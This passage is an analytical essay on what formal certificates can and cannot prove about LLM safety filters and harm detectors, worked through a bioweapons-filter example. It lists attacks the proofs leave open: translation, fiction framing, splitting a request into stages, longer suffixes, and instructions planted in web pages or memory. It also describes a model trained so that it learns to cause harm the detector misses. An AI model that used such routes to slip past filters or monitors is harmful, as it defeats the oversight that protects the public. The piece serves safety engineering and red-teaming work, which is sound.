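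For step 2, the company needs a filter small enough to verify. Suppose each request has ten words with five options each, which gives about 9.8 million versions of the request. The verifier proves that the filter flags every version of 400 of the 500 requests, and returns "unknown" for the other 100. Because the company drew the 500 at random, it can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the verifier would succeed on at least 77 percent of the pool. Each success covers every combination of synonyms, including the worst case, but the 77 percent is only an average over requests.

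Erase-and-check supports step 3. If the filter flags a request, the wrapper also rejects that request followed by any suffix of up to 20 tokens. The two guarantees combine because deleting the suffix leaves a synonym version of the request, which the verifier has shown the filter will flag. For each of the 400 requests, the company can prove that the wrapper rejects about 10^101 prompts, assuming GPT-2's vocabulary. But an attacker can still translate the request into another language, present it as a scene in a novel, or ask about each stage of the work separately.

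None of these guarantees supports steps 4 or 5. Step 4 can fail for ordinary organizational reasons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Even a perfect proof about the classifiers would not have covered those chats.

| Step | Formal or statistical support | Attacks still open | Other evidence needed |
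|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | At most 0.6% of the pool missed | Rare misses, unforeseen requests | New requests from independent experts |
| Synonyms | Proof for 400 of 500 requests | The other 100 requests, full rewording, translation | Attacks on the unproved requests, tests with paraphrases |
| Added text | Proof for suffixes of up to 20 tokens | Longer suffixes, text inserted elsewhere | Red-teaming with long prompts |
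| Every prompt filtered | None | Exempt accounts, other ways to reach the model | Code review, logs |
| No other prompt works | None | Gradual conversations, coded language | Red-teaming, monitoring, tests of what the model knows |

The last row will probably need the most work. In 2026, Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for successful attacks, on three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The company in the example would need similar evidence. It could also test whether the model knows enough to give working instructions, because gaps in the filter matter much less if it doesn't.

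Attackers choose the easiest attack that still works, so a guarantee against adversarial suffixes and synonym swaps lowers the risk only to the extent that the remaining attacks are harder. The gain may be real against automated attacks that depend on suffixes, but it is probably small against a patient person who can reword a question.

### Certificates on detectors

The company might instead certify a detector that watches for harm inside the model or in its answers. For any prompt, the probability of a harmful answer is the sum of two parts:

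P(harm) = P(harm, detector fires) + P(harm, detector silent).

A certificate that the detector does not trigger on any prompt in S makes the first part zero but leaves the second part unchanged. The certificate rules out harm on S only if harmful behavior always triggers the detector.

If the detector recognizes dangerous instructions in English but not in Welsh, a model that gives them only in Welsh could get the same certificate on the same prompt set as a model that never gives them. Even if the detector caught all 1,000 harmful English answers in a test, the test wouldn't reveal the difference between the models.

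If the software blocks every answer that triggers the detector, only the second part of the sum reaches users. For prompts outside the certified set, the company still has to show that a harmful answer would trigger the detector.

Training a model until it qualifies for the certificate can make the problem worse. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) warns that a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once a system optimizes for it. A model trained not to trigger the detector could learn to avoid harm, or to cause harm in ways the detector misses.

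### True certificates that don't support the claim

A certificate can be correct and still not cover the prompts the model receives in use. The company might certify a twelve-token request, but in the product that request follows a long system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and perhaps an hour of conversation. The certificate doesn't apply to these longer prompts unless S includes them.

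A guarantee may rest on a poor definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so a precise definition would need a detailed model of the world. One alternative is to require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs. Even if the company in the example proved that the assistant never names certain pathogens, a user could still get the dangerous steps with the name left out.

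A bound on the first token also leaves the rest of the answer unbounded. In a conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the next prompt, so the prompt set has to include everything the model might have written so far.

Tools and memory let text reach the model outside the user's message. If the assistant can read web pages, an attacker can put instructions on a page, and the assistant may read them after the filter has approved the user's question. If it keeps notes between conversations, something a user wrote on Monday can be part of the prompt on Friday. The prompt set would then have to include everything a tool could return or the memory could contain.

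Later fine-tuning changes the weights, and a proof about the old weights doesn't automatically hold for the new ones. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case should state which later changes it covers. Their sketch leaves a buffer for expected improvements and requires a new case once the system exceeds it. A certificate's buffer may be tiny. Suppose a detector in GPT-2 small computes a weighted sum of a normalized vector of length 27.7, and its certified score clears the threshold by 0.5. If only the detector's weights change, the proof still holds as long as the weight vector moves by no more than 0.5/27.7, or about 0.018. Fine-tuning the model itself usually changes many layers, so the verifier would have to run again. The guarantee from erase-and-check still holds after any fine-tuning of the assistant, as long as the filter stays the same.

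### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Most verifiers analyze models as if they used exact real numbers, but language models usually run in low precision. Many use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If one logit is 20.05 and another is 20, both are rounded to 20, so a certified margin of 0.05 between them would disappear even if every earlier calculation were exact.

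The networks that Szász and colleagues built show that a malicious builder can exploit such differences. The organizers of the 2026 verification competition also had to deal with them in networks that weren't built maliciously. In earlier years, they accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the specification within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could make two contradictory answers correct. One tool could prove that no input in a region breaks the property, while another returned an input slightly outside the region that did break it.

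Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the region. The organizers run the network on it with fixed software versions on a known processor type, then check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts in full. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 10^−4, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't be used to penalize a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also rounds, so a case very close to the boundary could come out differently on another machine.

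The gap of 0.125 between neighboring bfloat16 values is 1,250 times the competition's tolerance. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that conclusions based on treating a model's numbers as exact will be completely irrelevant. This seems too strong for a certificate that clears its threshold by a wide margin. A developer could make such a certificate reliable by also proving that rounding can't change the result by more than the margin. But rounding happens at every operation, so a verifier would have to track these errors through every layer, where they could grow like any other perturbation.

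### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Rounding is a small part of a wider dispute about whether formal methods can make advanced AI safe. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that formal methods can do this and that tests alone can't. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

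Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure.

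Critics reply that the most important properties can't be specified or proved. Hatfield-Dodds says that models with only a few billion parameters are already far too large for verification tools. He also argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that it matches reality. He would rather have researchers list the threats they worry about and examine each one directly. As an example of overreach, he cites a proposal to require proof that the DNA made by synthesis machines is safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

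Experience with physical machines supports part of this criticism. Engineers formally verified software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered bugs in the program, but not a faulty transistor or the landing itself. Biological systems are even harder to model. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, but predicting the effects of a new virus from first principles would require simulating a human body for much longer.

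Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

This is valid but can be weak. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guarantee is only 37 percent.

They also argue that an AI system able to take control from people would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing than the first argument, because a safety proof has to cover every path the system might take, while a dangerous plan has to work along only one. The argument also doesn't address misuse, since a person can do harm with a single correct recipe.

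Defenders' strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. Some defenders add that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be easy to verify. Narrower goals also look more realistic. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted locations. A list of forbidden sequences is much easier to write than a definition of safe DNA, although someone could still design a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

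The two sides agree more than the title of Hatfield-Dodds's talk suggests. He wants formal verification to be part of a portfolio of methods, and Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a portfolio that includes ordinary testing. AI systems can now do much of the proving, as Dalrymple and colleagues hoped, which weakens the objection that proofs take too much expert labor. But better provers don't make world models more accurate or specifications more complete.

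Much of this dispute doesn't concern bounds on a model's outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can prove only relations between inputs and outputs, but a worst-case bound over prompts is such a relation. Whether a logit can exceed a threshold depends on the weights, the prompt set and the arithmetic. The objections that do apply are that models are too large, that computers round numbers, and that harmful text is hard to define. The first is correct for now, since verifiers have handled only parts of GPT-2. Feakins and colleagues also expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose networks.

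A safety case can connect the two questions without a formal world model. A proof could establish that certain text never appears in the output, and biologists could judge whether a user could do serious harm without that text. The overall claim would then be only as reliable as the biologists' judgment, but reviewers could see exactly which parts of the argument are proved and which depend on that judgment.

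### Uses that don't require a complete proof

Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to influence decisions throughout development, and incomplete results from a verifier may be most useful during that process. For example, developers could use them to compare models on the same prompt set. Suppose the best attack on model A reaches 0.1 and its certificate is 0.2, while the best attack on model B reaches 0.3 and its certificate is 0.9. Model A provably has the lower worst case, because its certificate is below the best attack on B, even though neither worst case is known exactly. Comparing the certificates alone could mislead, because B's might be higher only because B is harder to verify.

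Developers can also use bounds to find weak layers. If the certified range doubles in most layers but grows fortyfold in one, that layer may be unusually sensitive, or the verifier may be loose there. Attacking the layer separately can help distinguish the two. If the attack produces nearly as large a change as the bound allows, the developers should consider retraining the layer. If it doesn't, they can try a slower, tighter method on that layer alone.

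The most direct use of a partial guarantee is to point red-teamers to the cases that the verifier can't prove. For one of the ten-word requests in the worked example, fixing two of the words gives 25 cases with 390,625 prompts each. If the verifier proves 22 of these cases, about 1.2 million prompts remain, and testing them all at a thousand prompts a second takes 20 minutes. If none of them fails, the test completes the proof, apart from rounding errors. For a twenty-word request, three unproven cases would contain about 10^13 prompts, too many to run, but red-teamers would still know where to search.

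The company can record the open cases in a hazard log, where safety engineers track dangers that still need action. Each entry could list the unproved prompts, the strongest attack found so far and the safeguard that covers them in the meantime. When the model changes or someone reports a new jailbreak, the company can rerun the verifier and update the log.
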